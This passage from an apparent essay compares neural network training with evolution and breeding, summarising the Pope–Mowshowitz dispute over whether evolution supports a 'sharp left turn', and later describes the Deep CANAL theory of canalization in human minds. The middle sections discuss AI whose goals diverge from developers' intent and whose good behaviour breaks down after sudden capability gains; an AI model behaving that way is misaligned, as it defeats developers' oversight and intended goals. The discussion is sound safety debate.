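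Unlike evolution, developers can create rare conditions on purpose. They can test a model on unusual inputs before releasing it, retrain it and test it again, while a wild population has no chance to prepare for a drought. But the tests have to differ from the training examples, as the speech models and the experiments on Claude show. Developers can also test only for conditions they think of.

### The dispute over evolutionary analogies

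An older argument about AI safety also uses the comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that led people to leave descendants, yet modern people use contraception. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use this example to argue that gradient descent will not reliably give AI systems the goals that developers intend. Soares has also argued that AI could undergo a "sharp left turn", in which its abilities suddenly become much more general and its earlier good behaviour breaks down. Supporters of this idea cite the rapid rise of human civilization as a precedent.

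Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects both uses of the analogy. He describes human history as a slow process in which evolution adjusts genes and a fast one in which each brain learns within its lifetime. At two updates per second, a brain would make about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. For most of the past, nearly all of that learning was lost at death. Once culture could preserve even one part in 10,000 of it, knowledge would have accumulated about 100,000 times as fast as evolution could add it. Developers do not discard an AI's learning in this way, so Pope does not expect a comparable jump in AI progress from starting to preserve it.

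Pope also denies that ancestral and modern humans illustrate a distribution shift. Modern people learn from childhood in modern conditions, so he compares them to a separate training run on different data, rather than to a model trained in one environment and then moved to another.

This objection also matters for the comparison with hidden genetic variation, because most of the animals in those experiments developed in the new environment. Whether it succeeds depends on what corresponds to the network's weights. For traits such as wing veins and gut length, genes are a suitable counterpart. Development then corresponds to the network's calculation, and the tadpoles' genes stayed fixed while their diet changed. For human behaviour, it suits the comparison better to treat the brain as the weights, as in Pope's account, in which case a new environment changes the weights too.

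Critics have challenged Pope's account of evolutionary history as well as his conclusion. Animals pass information to their young through teaching, hormones, microbes and changes to their surroundings. If such channels evolve easily, it would be surprising if an enormous gain had remained unused until human culture appeared.

Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, considers it "quite a leap" to stop citing evolution altogether because one event in human history has a specific explanation. He argues that the same standard would rule out most comparisons between historical cases. He also argues that people would surely worry less about AI if humans had consciously pursued genetic fitness and civilization had grown slowly over millions of years, so the actual history must count as some evidence.

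Pope answered in a long comment on the response. He argues that what matters is whether the same causes play the same role in both cases, not how closely the cases resemble each other. If culture would have produced a sharp left turn in humans anyway, that turn is no evidence of a general tendency that would also affect AI. He considers the imagined slow history nearly impossible and says it would overturn most of his understanding of how learning systems improve.

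Pope's test is sensible, but it does not rule out every comparison. The two-weight example shows a cause common to both settings, because neither training nor selection can remove a difference that never affects performance. The example does not predict how large such differences will be in a real network, and it has no bearing on sudden gains in ability, so the case for a sharp left turn needs much more than this shared mechanism.

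Another proposal is to compare training with selective breeding. A breeder chooses the animals' conditions and which behaviour to reward, as a developer chooses training data and rewards. Dogs are the encouraging example, since people bred them to live with humans and most breeds rarely attack without provocation. Gradient descent should be more precise than breeding because it adjusts each weight directly instead of relying on useful mutations. It can also give a network complex concepts that breeders would struggle to build into a genome.

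Breeding is a better description of the developer's control, but it does not guarantee good behaviour in new conditions. We can infer little from dogs' success with people about how a far more capable animal with a dog's motives would act. Breeders choose which trait to select for, but the side effects depend on the system, as they did in the experiments on fluorescent proteins and ribozymes.

### The two landscapes of Deep CANAL

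Deep CANAL uses neural networks to explain the human mind, rather than biology to explain networks. Arthur Juliani, Adam Safron and Ryota Kanai proposed it in 2024 to refine Carhart-Harris and colleagues' theory of overly fixed habits. If canalization always means too much rigidity, conditions that seem to involve too little are hard to explain. They therefore distinguish two landscapes, which the essay *The First Canal Paper* compares to the use and the training of an AI model.

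The inference landscape concerns what a person thinks or does from moment to moment. In Waddington's picture, this is the ball's movement over an existing surface. The training landscape concerns how learning changes the surface. For example, a believer stays on the same surface when moving from one religious text to another, but has a new one after losing their faith. *Neural Geometrodynamics, Complexity, and Plasticity* draws the same division between fast brain dynamics and slower changes. Either landscape can be too canalized or not canalized enough.

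| Landscape | Too little canalization | Too much canalization |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | Underfitting: responses are too general or inconsistent | Overfitting: responses are too specific to past experience |
| Training | New learning overwrites old learning | Learning becomes difficult |

Juliani and colleagues tentatively classify autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder as conditions with too little canalization in inference and too much in training. In their account, people with these conditions use mental circuits inconsistently and have difficulty changing them.

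An objection in the essay is that many other researchers describe autism as overfitting, which would put it on the opposite side of the inference landscape. If the theory fits either placement, it does not yet make firm predictions. Researchers could make it more testable by measuring the two properties separately, for instance how consistently a person responds during a stable task and how quickly they adjust when its rules change.
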